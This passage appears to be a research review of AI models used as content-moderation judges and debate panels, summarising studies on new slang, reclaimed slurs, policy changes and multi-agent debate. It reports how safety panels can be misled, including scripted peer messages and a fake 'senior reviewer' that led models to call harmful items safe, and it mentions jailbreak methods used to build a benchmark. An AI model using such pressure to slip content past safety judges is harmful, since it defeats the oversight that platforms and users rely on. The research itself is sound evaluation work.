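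The second experiment tests new words more directly. It used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except for one term, which was familiar in one sentence and had emerged between 2020 and 2023 in the other. Three annotators labeled the sentences as hateful or not. Six of the 20 models labeled the two sentences differently in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Google's Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer, did so in only 2.9% and had the highest F1. A few models never did because they gave every sentence the same label.

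A model's rank on four standard hate-speech benchmarks was a poor predictor of its rank in both experiments. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and every uncertainty interval included zero. With so few models, a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed.

Explaining a new term or event to the judge helps somewhat. For *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote 194 prompts using slang or events from after July 2024, so that readers couldn't tell whether a prompt was safe unless they knew the reference. The 13 judges included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from late 2025. Adding a short explanation raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%, and let some smaller models compete with GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. An unrelated explanation made no notable difference, so the judges seem to have used the content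 of the correct one.

In a second set, with prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explaining regional terms did not consistently help, probably because most judges already knew them. A forum could keep a glossary and add the relevant entry to the prompt, but noticing a new term and learning what it means usually requires someone who spends time in the community.

### New situations

A glossary helps less when a word is familiar but its meaning depends on who is speaking. Members of a community sometimes reclaim a slur and use it with pride or affection among themselves, while outsiders still use it as an insult. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether moderation systems can distinguish these uses. They used 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five people from the community that the slur targets.

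The audit tested eight language models from 2024 or earlier: four general models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems. Their agreement with the raters' majority label ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. It was lowest for the slur reclaimed within Black communities, where the best kappa was 0.04. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right on about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only when the prompt included definitions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

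Some of this disagreement comes from the setup. The raters assumed that the author belonged to the community. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard instead judged whether the text was unsafe or harmful, and Chance and Chang counted a "yes" as "derogatory". A person who saw only the post and had to guess the speaker's identity might also have made mistakes. But a platform that uses WildGuard gets the same verdicts, whatever their cause, and would remove the same posts.

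Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use raised the F1 of four systems and lowered that of two others. Some of the improvement came from greater leniency rather than a better reading of the text. ShieldGemma flagged fewer harmless posts partly because its average estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones.

The definitions changed the judges' explanations more than their decisions. Words from the definition of reclaimed use, and even the word "reclamatory" from the prompt, became common in explanations of why a post was derogatory. A forum that asks its judges for reasons should therefore not treat a reason that repeats the rule's wording as evidence that the judge applied the rule. In a deliberating panel, such a reason might also persuade the other judges.

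The companion-chatbot screenshot poses the same problem, because its meaning depends on who is asking for secrecy. An operator can supply that fact in the prompt, but the forum may not know who wrote a post or what came before it. Researchers have also done little testing on this kind of content. Ren and colleagues reviewed earlier work on safety judges and found that it rarely used conversations between people and AI systems.

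### New rules

When a forum changes its rules, a judge has to apply the new rules even where they conflict with what the model learned in training. In Liao and colleagues' experiment with companion chats, adding the relevant rule helped one guard model and slightly hurt two others. Alloula and colleagues tested more broadly whether judges follow changed rules by keeping the content fixed and changing the policy. A changed policy might, for example, allow sexual content or ban even neutral information about a sensitive subject. They found that judges mostly kept applying their original standard of safety despite the instructions.

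They suggest that safety training creates a strong association between some kinds of content and the word "unsafe". They therefore predicted that judges would follow an unusual policy more readily if the labels were "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". An operator could test this with a few dozen labelled posts.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 62 pairs of nearly identical images, one with a harmful detail and one without. People labeled each image under five policies. The most permissive policy allowed every image, while the strictest banned 59% of them, including pictures of couples kissing. The table compares some of the models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, with two programs that ignore both the image and the policy. The first score column is accuracy and the second is F1, both as percentages.

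| Judge | Everything allowed | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Program that flags nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Program that flags everything | 0 | 74 |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47 | 70 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49 | 65 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16 | 52 |

None of these judges scored well in both columns, as a judge that followed the policies would. Llama Guard and GLM-4V-9B appear to have given nearly every image the same verdict, so a high score under one policy doesn't show that they applied it. QwenGuard-7B had scored 85% on a benchmark based on the policy it was trained on, but averaged 33% across these five policies. The two extreme policies are deliberately strange, and a forum's new rule will usually be closer to what models were trained on. Larger and newer models may also do better.

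Tests on text suggest the same, but with less human checking. *GMP* (2026) reports that more than 20 language models struggled with moderation rules that contradicted their training. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guard models on examples based on over 150 real policies. Llama Guard 4, from 2025, had an F1 of 0.62 to 0.66 on social-media rules but only 0.05 on rules from the EU AI Act. However, a language model wrote these examples after being told to break or follow a given rule, and each example was labeled according to that instruction. If the model was told to write a violation but failed, a judge that correctly found no violation would be marked wrong.

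It is also unclear how accurately people would apply rules supplied in the prompt. *SafePyramid* (2026), another benchmark of such rules, had people review its labels but did not measure how accurately trained auditors apply the rules. Without that comparison, a low score could mean that the judge is poor or that the rule is hard to apply.

### Recognising which rules need judgement

An operator could limit the damage from all these failures by letting judges handle the clear cases and pass the rest to a person, but only if the judges can tell which cases are clear. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested a related ability by asking whether models can distinguish rules that a fixed procedure can check from rules that need interpretation. For example, checking "Logs are retained for twenty-four months" only requires comparing dates, while deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" requires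 judgement.

Rhodes split rules into single conditions and had four models sort them: GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, and versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus that the paper does not date. The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. On conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance, the kappas fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. Over-claiming means labelling a condition as one that a fixed check can settle when it needs judgement. This is usually more dangerous than the opposite mistake, under-claiming, because nobody then reviews the case.

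The table also includes a small reasoning model from 2025 that Rhodes added later. The regulatory rates for Claude Opus's over-claims and the reasoning model's under-claims are calculated from other published figures.

| Model | Over-claims, regulations | Under-claims, regulations | Over-claims, an AI agent's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
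| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 41% | 10% | 92% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulations and the least cautious of the original four on the rules of a working credit agent. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical because they contain the names of data fields, such as "customer_consent_logged". An operator who chose the most cautious model on one set of rules could therefore get one of the least cautious on another. Requiring unanimity did not remove all the errors, since all four original models called 41 of the agent's conditions checkable and were wrong about seven of them.

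The models' answers also depended on wording. When Rhodes reworded conditions using neutral templates that kept their meaning, GPT-4o changed its answer on 44% of the disputed conditions and 7% of the clear ones. More detailed instructions with worked examples made the models agree with each other more often. But on the 71 regulatory conditions where this turned disagreement into unanimity, the unanimous answer was right 58% of the time, while always answering "checkable" would have been right 75% of the time.

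The evidence for dangerous over-claiming is weaker than the table suggests. The figures for the agent's rules rest on 24 conditions, 20 of which are marked in the rule set as needing both a fixed check and judgement. For the regulations, another language model supplied the reference labels. Rhodes also had one person label 53 whole financial rules, and on these the four models over-claimed 3% to 18% of the time but under-claimed 45% to 85%. Their main error was labelling rules as needing judgement when a fixed check would do, which costs money but leaves fewer violations unreviewed. The study also tested models on rules rather than posts, and a judge that can't classify rules might still notice that a particular post is hard.

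A company with thousands of regulations may need to automate this sorting, but moderators of a forum with a dozen rules can do it themselves by marking the conditions that need judgement, such as "manipulation that harms a person", when they write each rule.

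## Debate experiments on questions with known answers

An operator might let judges discuss an unfamiliar post that they struggle to label individually. If a judge then switches from "benign" to "harmful" while people still dispute the label, nobody can tell whether the discussion corrected a mistake or caused one. Researchers already know the answers to exam questions and fact checks, so they can count how often discussion changes a wrong verdict to a right one and how often it does the reverse.

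### The standard protocol

Researchers usually call this kind of deliberation multi-agent debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. All agents read one another's latest answers and reasons, then answer again. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
3. A majority vote on the final answers decides the result.

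The fairest baseline for debate is a vote on the answers from step 1, because having several votes may fully explain why a debate beats a single agent. Choi and colleagues made this comparison on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model from 2024. The table shows average accuracy when every agent could read all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
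| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting without discussion did best for both models. But for Qwen, the whole gap between the vote and the two-round debate comes from 100 arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen's vote and debate scored about the same (73.2% and 73.4%), while Llama's vote still led by 2.5 points.

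In one of the benchmarks, agents had to pick the more helpful and less harmful of two chatbot replies. Every method scored between 44% and 54% on the 300 pairs, where guessing would score 50%, so these results give almost no evidence about whether discussion improves judgements of harm.

Giving the copies different roles didn't change the overall pattern. Copies of Qwen assigned the roles of mathematician, lawyer, economist, programmer and general assistant solved 93.7% of school maths problems by voting and 80.3% after two rounds of debate. On professional medicine questions, a team that included doctor and psychologist roles did slightly better with debate than with voting (84.2% against 82.4%), a difference of five questions.

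### Why discussion may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 7 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one answers correctly with probability 0.7. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for each agent that gave that answer, including itself.

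Suppose three agents all start with these counts. On average, 2.1 of their three answers will be right, so each agent's expected probability of being right after one round is

(7 + 2.1) / (10 + 3) = 0.7

In any particular debate, the probability rises to 10/13 (77%) if all three agents answer correctly and falls to 8/13 (62%) if only one does. These changes cancel out on average. The probability is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current one.

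Discussion can still make the panel less accurate by making the agents' answers more alike. If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If discussion makes them unanimous but each is still right 70% of the time on average, voting adds nothing and the panel is right only 70% of the time.

The theorem depends on two main assumptions. The first is that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, which holds for identical copies that all read each other. The second is that every answer carries the same weight, however good its reasoning is. For panels whose members start with different beliefs, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about a measure of the group's collective belief. In their experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

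The result no longer holds when something gives right answers more weight than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this by using the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a right answer, which raised Qwen's average to between 82% and 84%, well above the plain vote. An operator has no answer key for new content, so the team also tried steering agents toward the previous round's majority. The average was then 74% to 76%, which was better than ordinary debate but still below voting without discussion.

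### A theorem in favour of discussion

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove the opposite, that debate beats the initial majority vote. In their model, agents use each other's responses to work out which interpretation of the task is correct. A response that fits the correct interpretation especially well moves the other agents toward that interpretation, so one good argument can outweigh several poor ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes the two theorems as complementary and only seemingly opposed, since they rest on different assumptions.

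Hu and colleagues' assumptions are hard for a harm panel to meet. At least one agent must start from the correct interpretation, and that interpretation must make a correct answer more likely than any other interpretation does. Hu and colleagues concede that this may not hold well for highly ambiguous tasks. Agents' responses must also be independent once the interpretation is fixed. This assumption fails if agents copy each other or share strong biases, as copies of one base model probably do.

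The experiments used seven copies of a model and up to ten rounds. Debate beat voting in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in six and tied in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on all six benchmarks, rising from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, a test of judging ability. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench.

These results conflict less with Choi and colleagues' results than the theorems suggest. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On Hu and colleagues' four text benchmarks, debate scored an average of 1.1 points below voting with Qwen and 1.5 points below with Llama. Debate's gains over voting came from Gemini and, by smaller margins, from Gemma 3 4B.

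Debate also left few split votes that could flag the remaining errors for human review. On the JudgeBench benchmark, the number of correct agents varied widely before discussion, but after two rounds most panels had either all seven agents right or all seven wrong.

Several later papers identify what could help a discussion reach the right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that weighting answers by confidence helps if agents are more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about an agent's private critique of its peers' arguments, which training can improve. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, express the strength of such evidence in votes. If two agents give a wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and the model had no prior preference between the two answers, the right answer prevails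 only if the evidence for it is worth more than one extra vote.

Zhao and colleagues found that debate improved accuracy for Qwen3-4B but not for the older Qwen2.5-3B. With the same budget of 20 answers per question, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% with debate and 71.6% with voting. Most of the difference came from one 60-question exam subject labelled "Moral", where accuracy was 50% with debate and 30% with voting. Without that subject, the averages were 78.3% with debate and 77.5% with voting.

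### Counting losses and corrections

Average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when discussion corrects many wrong answers and spoils many right ones. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, therefore recorded whether the majority was right before and after each discussion. Each panel had three copies of one model, which discussed multiple-choice questions for three rounds. The table shows the results for one panel, which used GLM-4.6, on 200 questions.

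| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial majority right | 146 kept | 6 lost |
| Initial majority wrong | 5 corrected | 43 unrepaired |

The discussion changed whether the majority was right on 11 questions, but accuracy fell only from 76% to 75.5%. If every question has a majority before and after discussion, the change in accuracy is the number of corrections minus the number of losses, divided by the number of questions.

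Three small open models produced most of the 6,925 debates in the main dataset, which covers six models. Discussion undid 253 correct majorities, 149 of them in the first round. To test whether operators should prevent these losses by ignoring the discussion, Li and colleagues replayed the 6,525 debates by open models and always kept the initial majority. This saved 251 correct verdicts but lost 804 corrections, so accuracy was 8.5 points lower than with debate. Always keeping the initial majority would have been worthwhile only to an operator who considered losing a correct verdict at least 3.2 times as bad as missing a correction.

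The risk of losing a correct majority depended heavily on the model. In a comparison of 14 models, DeepSeek's model lost none of its correct majorities, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2%, Llama 3.1 8B lost 8% and Phi-4-mini lost 10%. Six Qwen models lost 25% on average (range 5% to 48%). Claude and Llama changed their answers about equally often (71% and 73%), so one could not tell from the number of changes which model was more likely to abandon a correct answer.

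Some of the benefit may come from having more than two answer options. Three agents that each choose a different option have no majority, and in the main analysis Li and colleagues broke such ties alphabetically. They counted ties separately in a follow-up with 11 sets of debates by reasoning models. Their published counts add up to 322 right majorities lost and 281 wrong ones corrected. The number of right answers still rose by 284 across 14,296 debates, because discussion settled many questions that had started without a majority. Three judges that choose between "harmful" and "benign" always have a majority, so a panel like the forum's couldn't gain this way.

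In a related test, each agent revised its answer after rereading only its own previous response. Across 12 settings, this was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when ties counted as wrong. When ties were instead scored by the expected accuracy of picking one of the tied answers at random, self-revision ranged from 1.6 points less accurate than debate to 0.4 points more accurate. Much of the benefit of seeing peers' responses therefore came from breaking ties.

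### Shifting the threshold without new evidence

A panel's accuracy can also change because the panel becomes stricter or more lenient, even if the judges gain no new information. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) studied this with three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat that decided whether a supplied text supported a claim. The copies played a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. Each judged alone, read the others' arguments and judged again. A fixed rule then combined the verdicts, normally by majority.

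The panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single judge's on VitaminC, which tests Wikipedia claims with subtle edits, to 4.4 points below on SciFact, which tests scientific claims. Of the other four datasets, three gave inconclusive results and one showed a small gain, with the panel scoring 50.5% where guessing would score 50%.

These figures don't isolate the effect of debate, because the single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge, the panel went from 8.5 points ahead on VitaminC to 1.3 points behind.

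The same problem affects part of the evidence for a shifted threshold. On VitaminC, the panel accepted 76% of supported claims and GPT-5 mini accepted 58%, while both rejected unsupported claims about equally often. On RAGTruth, which tests for unsupported statements in generated text, the panel was stricter than GPT-5 mini. Ji attributes these differences mainly to a shifted threshold, but two models can have different thresholds before any discussion starts.

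Ji's evidence from within the panel is more informative. Second-round arguments had a median distance in meaning of 0.068 from the first-round material, where 0 means no difference. Most therefore added little, though a short but decisive remark, such as a corrected date, could have little effect on this measure. Reading the earlier arguments may still have helped. On WiCE, another set of Wikipedia claims, panels scored 83.6% when agents could see the previous round and 78.8% when they couldn't. The model was the same in both conditions, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of discussion than the headline figures do.

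Rewriting the role descriptions removed few of the errors. Ji tested the original prompts and seven rewritten sets on 120 new items. The best set made the panel readier to reach a verdict, and accuracy rose from 53% to 59% because the panel correctly judged seven items on which it had originally abstained. The improvement was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the seven alternatives tested. On 49 items, the panel was wrong under every set of prompts, usually because it rejected a claim that the text supported.

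The three judges also made many of the same errors. The advocate and the domain expert had error correlations of 0.67 to 0.93 across the datasets, so they could often outvote the skeptic with the same mistake. The average correlation across all pairs of judges was about 0.67, which makes the three judges worth roughly 1.3 independent votes.

*SLMJury* provides the same-model comparison that Ji's main experiment lacks. Small language models read a question, a reference answer and a student's solution, and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the solution was correct. In the debates, three agents criticised and refined their verdicts for up to five rounds. No debate on this task beat the panel's strongest member. Copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.0% after debate, compared with 87.8% for one copy alone, and copies of Phi-4-mini scored 86.9%, compared with 87.6%. The best mixed panel scored 84.5%,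 3.3 points below its strongest member.

The paper suggests that a yes-or-no verdict gives judges little to exchange, so a confident wrong verdict can spread more easily than a useful correction. The reference answer may also have left little for peers to add, since every judge could check the solution against it. The finding covers only one debate procedure and small models. Voting without discussion hardly helped either, with the best three-judge vote scoring 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge.

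### Supplying what the judge doesn't know

In another form of debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a separate judge decides which is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges chose between two statements, read three turns from each debater, and then chose again.

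| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for humans, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Human accuracy started below 50% partly because the researchers recruited similar numbers of people with correct and mistaken general beliefs about each topic. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which might be wrong, and people's accuracy did not improve (51% before and 49% after). Hearing both sides seems to have improved accuracy, although people were still wrong about 40% of the time after a debate.

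Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The human judges were not experts, while the models' training data probably included the relevant facts. But humans and models differ in many other ways, and judges who start at 41% have more room to improve than judges who start at 93%. Gemma's fall shows that a judge's lack of knowledge is not enough for debate to help, because a weak judge may be unable to tell which argument is better.

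More confident human judges were right more often. Among those who read debates alone or before a group discussion, 61% were right after the debate, compared with 74% of those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. In Ji's panels, the correlation between confidence and being right was only 0.10. Weighting votes by confidence should therefore help the human judges more than Ji's panels.

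### Combining different knowledge

Carro and colleagues also let groups of judges discuss the debates they had read. The accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1% during discussion, a change that could be due to chance. Panels of seven drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the experiment doesn't show that the different models caused the improvement. Human groups didn't improve with discussion (63.0% before and 62.2% after), although combining their separate judgements by vote worked well.

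The researchers used prompts to give some judges correct general beliefs and others mistaken ones, so they could see which judges changed their answers. In panels of three copies of a model, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. A judge on a harm panel could likewise change its answer because it is outnumbered, even if no other judge has answered its argument.

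In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority who were right gave up the correct answer 17% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted it 9% of the time. In mixed panels of seven, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11% and 28%. These results are harder to interpret because the prompts told judges both to answer from an assigned perspective and to change their position if the arguments were strong enough. Some judges may have held their position because they were following the first instruction.

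For discussion to spread a right answer, at least one judge usually has to have it. Zhao and colleagues make this precise by splitting corrections into those where a minority already had the right answer and those where nobody did:

Gain over voting = H × R + N × I − V × L

H is the share of questions on which at least one panel member starts with the right answer but the initial vote is wrong, and R is the fraction of these that discussion corrects. N is the share on which no panel member starts with the right answer, and I is the fraction of these on which the right answer emerges during discussion and wins. V is the share on which the initial vote is right, and L is the fraction of these that discussion makes wrong.

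Suppose two panels each vote correctly on 70% of questions before debate. Debate corrects 40% of the wrong verdicts where a minority had the right answer and 10% of those where nobody did, but it overturns 5% of the right verdicts. In a varied panel, a minority has the right answer on 20% of questions and nobody has it on 10%, so debate raises accuracy by 8 + 1 − 3.5 = 5.5 percentage points. In a panel of near-identical copies, those shares are 8% and 22%, so the gain is 3.2 + 2.2 − 3.5 = 1.9 points. If debate overturned 10% of right verdicts instead, the varied panel would still gain 2 points, but the copies would lose 1.6.

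The forum's judges all read the same screenshot. If they are also copies of one model, they all have the same knowledge, so discussion can help mainly when one copy notices a detail that the others missed and can point to it. Different models might have different knowledge of companion chatbots, and a judge that could look up earlier messages in the conversation would add new evidence.

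## Panels that label harm: experiments and labelling projects

Researchers have also tested panels on harmful content. Debate improved the labels in one experiment and worsened them in another. In a third, a panel flagged every harmless item after its members read one misleading message. Most of the content came from established safety benchmarks, so these results are better evidence of how panels label familiar harms than of how they label posts like the companion-chatbot screenshot.

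### A critic, a defender and a judge

The best result for debate comes from a pipeline that works like a small court. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, designed it to decide whether a chatbot had given real help with a harmful request. It has four steps:

1. A screening step labels obvious refusals as safe, so they skip the debate.
2. A model picks the five safety aspects that matter most for the case and removes garbled or distracting text from the reply.
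3. A critic argues that the reply is harmful, and a defender offers innocent readings or context that the critic left out. They argue about the five aspects for up to three rounds, but stop early if they agree on the level of risk or start repeating themselves.
4. A judge reads the exchange and scores the risk from 1 to 10. The pipeline converts this score into "harmful" or "benign".

The critic, defender and judge run on one small base model with different prompts. The critic and defender have fixed sides and only the judge decides, so there is no vote.

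To test the pipeline, Lin and colleagues built a benchmark of 11,100 chatbot replies to 100 harmful requests. Some requests were plain, and others used one of 11 attack methods to get past the chatbots' safeguards. One person scored each reply. If that score and the scores from GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model spanned more than two points, two more people rescored the reply without seeing the models' scores.

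| Judge | Kappa with human labels | Cost compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.76 | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, full pipeline | 0.73 | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B, pipeline without debate | 0.57 | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B, JailJudge (an earlier multi-agent method) | 0.55 | 48% |
| ShieldGemma 9B, a guard model | 0.35 | not available |

One round of debate raised kappa from 0.57 to 0.70, and two more rounds raised it to 0.74. A fourth and fifth round lowered it slightly. Choosing five aspects in advance mattered much less, since three rounds without them still reached 0.72. The pipeline also beat JailJudge when run with three smaller Qwen models and when tested on a second dataset (0.68 against 0.60).

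These gains are large, but the opposition between critic and defender may not have caused all of them. Three rounds of debate cost over three times as much as no debate, and the published comparisons don't include a vote among judges at the same cost as the debate.

The rule for rescoring may also have favoured GPT-4o. If the first person made the same mistake as both models, nobody checked the score, while a mistake the models didn't share was likely to be checked. Qwen3-14B may therefore be even closer to GPT-4o than the table suggests.

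All 100 requests involve harms that safety researchers already knew well. The choice of aspects could become a weakness with a new harm, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the debate could miss harms outside the five chosen aspects. If the model picked violence, crime, sexual content, privacy and self-harm for the companion-chatbot screenshot, neither side would be likely to mention the user's isolation from her family.

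### Debate that raises false alarms

In *DialogGuard*, Luo and Laban (2026) tested debate on harms closer to the one in the screenshot: privacy violations, discrimination, manipulation, psychological harm and insults. For each kind of harm, they took 400 human-labelled chatbot replies, half of them harmful, from a public dataset. They compared four ways of using a single base model.

The simplest method used one judge, which scored each reply once. In a corrected pair, a second judge read the first judge's score and reasons before giving its own score, and the final score was a weighted average of the two. In the debate, one agent argued that the reply was harmful and another that it was safe, for up to two rounds, and a judge then decided. The last method took a majority vote over 10, 20 or 40 answers to the same prompt.

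The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The averages and the last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Method | Accuracy, average of five harms | Accuracy, manipulation | Manipulative replies caught | Harmless replies flagged as manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80.0% | 77.0% | 95% | 41% |
| Corrected pair | 84.7% | 80.0% | 94% | 34% |
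| Debate | 72.6% | 62.0% | 99% | 75% |
| Vote over ten answers | 79.8% | 76.5% | 95% | 42% |

Debate caught almost every manipulative reply but also flagged three quarters of the harmless ones. Its average F1 was lower than the single judge's for all three base models. Voting made almost no difference, and voting over 40 answers was no better than voting over 10, which fits the earlier finding that copies of a model mostly make the same errors.

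Luo and Laban credit the corrected pair's advantage to the interaction between its two judges, but one of their checks casts doubt on this. They varied the weight of the first judge's score from 0 to 1, where 1 gives the second judge no influence on the result, and the final scores tracked the human labels about equally well throughout. The advantage may instead come from asking the first judge to write out its reasons, which the single judge didn't have to do.

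The judges' starting accuracy was similar in both studies, so it can't explain why debate helped in one and hurt in the other. When half the replies are harmful, an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a kappa of 0.60, close to Qwen3-14B's 0.57 before debate. The kind of harm may matter more. A defender can often use the text to show that a reply contains no usable instructions, but it is harder to show that an emotional reply is not manipulative, so the critic may win too often. Neither study tested this explanation, but the forum's rule against manipulation resembles Luo and Laban's task more than the other study's.

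### Six judges and one misleading message

In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) studied what happens when every member of a panel reads the same wrong verdict before voting. Six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters labelled 200 items from each of six safety datasets. The items included chatbot replies, user requests, toxic dialogue and everyday moral choices.

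Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading short messages from six peers. In the main condition, all six peers asserted the wrong label, with lines such as "My current choice is A." In the control condition, all six abstained. The researchers scripted these messages, so the panel members never saw each other's real verdicts. The panel flagged an item if at least four of its six members did.

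All six models called the harmless question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe when they judged alone, but unsafe after the peers had called it unsafe. The next table gives the false-alarm rates across all six datasets. Its last column shows what the panel's rate would be if its members had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently.

| What the members saw | Average member | Panel | Panel with independent errors |
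|---|---|---|---|
| Only the item | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six peers asserting "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

The message affected clear cases as well as borderline ones. In three of the datasets, models switched to "unsafe" on 86% of the harmless items that they had first rated 0 out of 10 for severity.

The panel's miss rate hardly changed when the peers called harmful items safe. It rose from 6.3% with silent peers to 7.7%, while the average member's rose from 8.2% to 22.1%.

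Hu and Qu examined cases where the peers contradicted the verdict a model had given when the peers were silent, whether or not the peers were right. The models followed the peers in 75% of cases where the peers said "unsafe" and 17% of cases where they said "safe". The results differed greatly between models.

| Model | Followed pushes towards "unsafe" | Followed pushes towards "safe" |
|---|---|---|
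| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% (only 24 cases) | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.5% | 17% |
| OLMo 2 7B | no cases | 0% |

OLMo has no cases in the first column because it already called every item unsafe when the peers were silent.

These differences explain why voting amplified the false alarms but not the misses. When the peers said "unsafe", four models almost always followed and OLMo was flagging everything anyway, so five of the six votes were usually wrong. Only Qwen2.5-32B tended to resist, and the others outvoted it. The average false-alarm rate of 87.5% matches a panel in which five members flag every harmless item and the sixth flags a quarter of them. When the peers said "safe", only Qwen2.5-7B usually gave in, and the other members correctly outvoted it.

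Measuring error correlation would not have revealed the problem. The panel was most accurate when its members judged alone, yet their errors on harmless items correlated at 0.33. After the misleading message, the panel's error rate matched the prediction for independent errors, because the members were almost always wrong and their errors therefore had little variation to correlate.

The experiment shows how a panel responds when a discussion starts with wrong labels, without measuring how often that happens. The real panel's first vote was right on 78% of the harmless items, so a real discussion would usually start with a correct majority. But even a single peer asserting the wrong label raised the rate at which members abandoned a correct "safe" verdict by about 12 percentage points.

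The silent peers also had a surprisingly large effect. Gemma's average severity score for harmless items rose from 0.6 out of 10 to 7.6 after it read six lines in which reviewers abstained. This suggests that some of these models react to being asked again or to the mention of reviewers. The prompt listed "unsafe" as option A, so a preference for the first option could explain some of the difference between the two directions.

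Most of the six models were small, and all are now old. Hu and Qu also tried four OpenAI models on about 40 harmless items from each of three datasets. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to "unsafe" on every item it had first called safe, GPT-4o mini on 78% to 95% and GPT-4.1 mini on 8% to 20%. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, switched on 12% to 58%, so newer models did not consistently switch less often. Hu and Qu didn't test the flagship models of late 2026.

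Pressure to label an item "safe" can be more effective when it seems to come from an expert. When a message from a "senior reviewer" called harmful items safe, Qwen2.5-7B reversed 99% of its correct verdicts and Llama 76%, while Mistral and OLMo reversed none. A forum that presents one judge to the others as its senior moderator could therefore miss more harmful items. Telling Qwen2.5-7B afterwards to think independently restored only 44% of its shifted verdicts. Hu and Qu suggest keeping the members' contexts separate, which would block such a shared message altogether.

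### What groups converge on when they discuss moral dilemmas

Two studies followed real discussions between models about moral questions with no established correct answers. These discussions show what models say to each other, which experiments with scripted peers can't.

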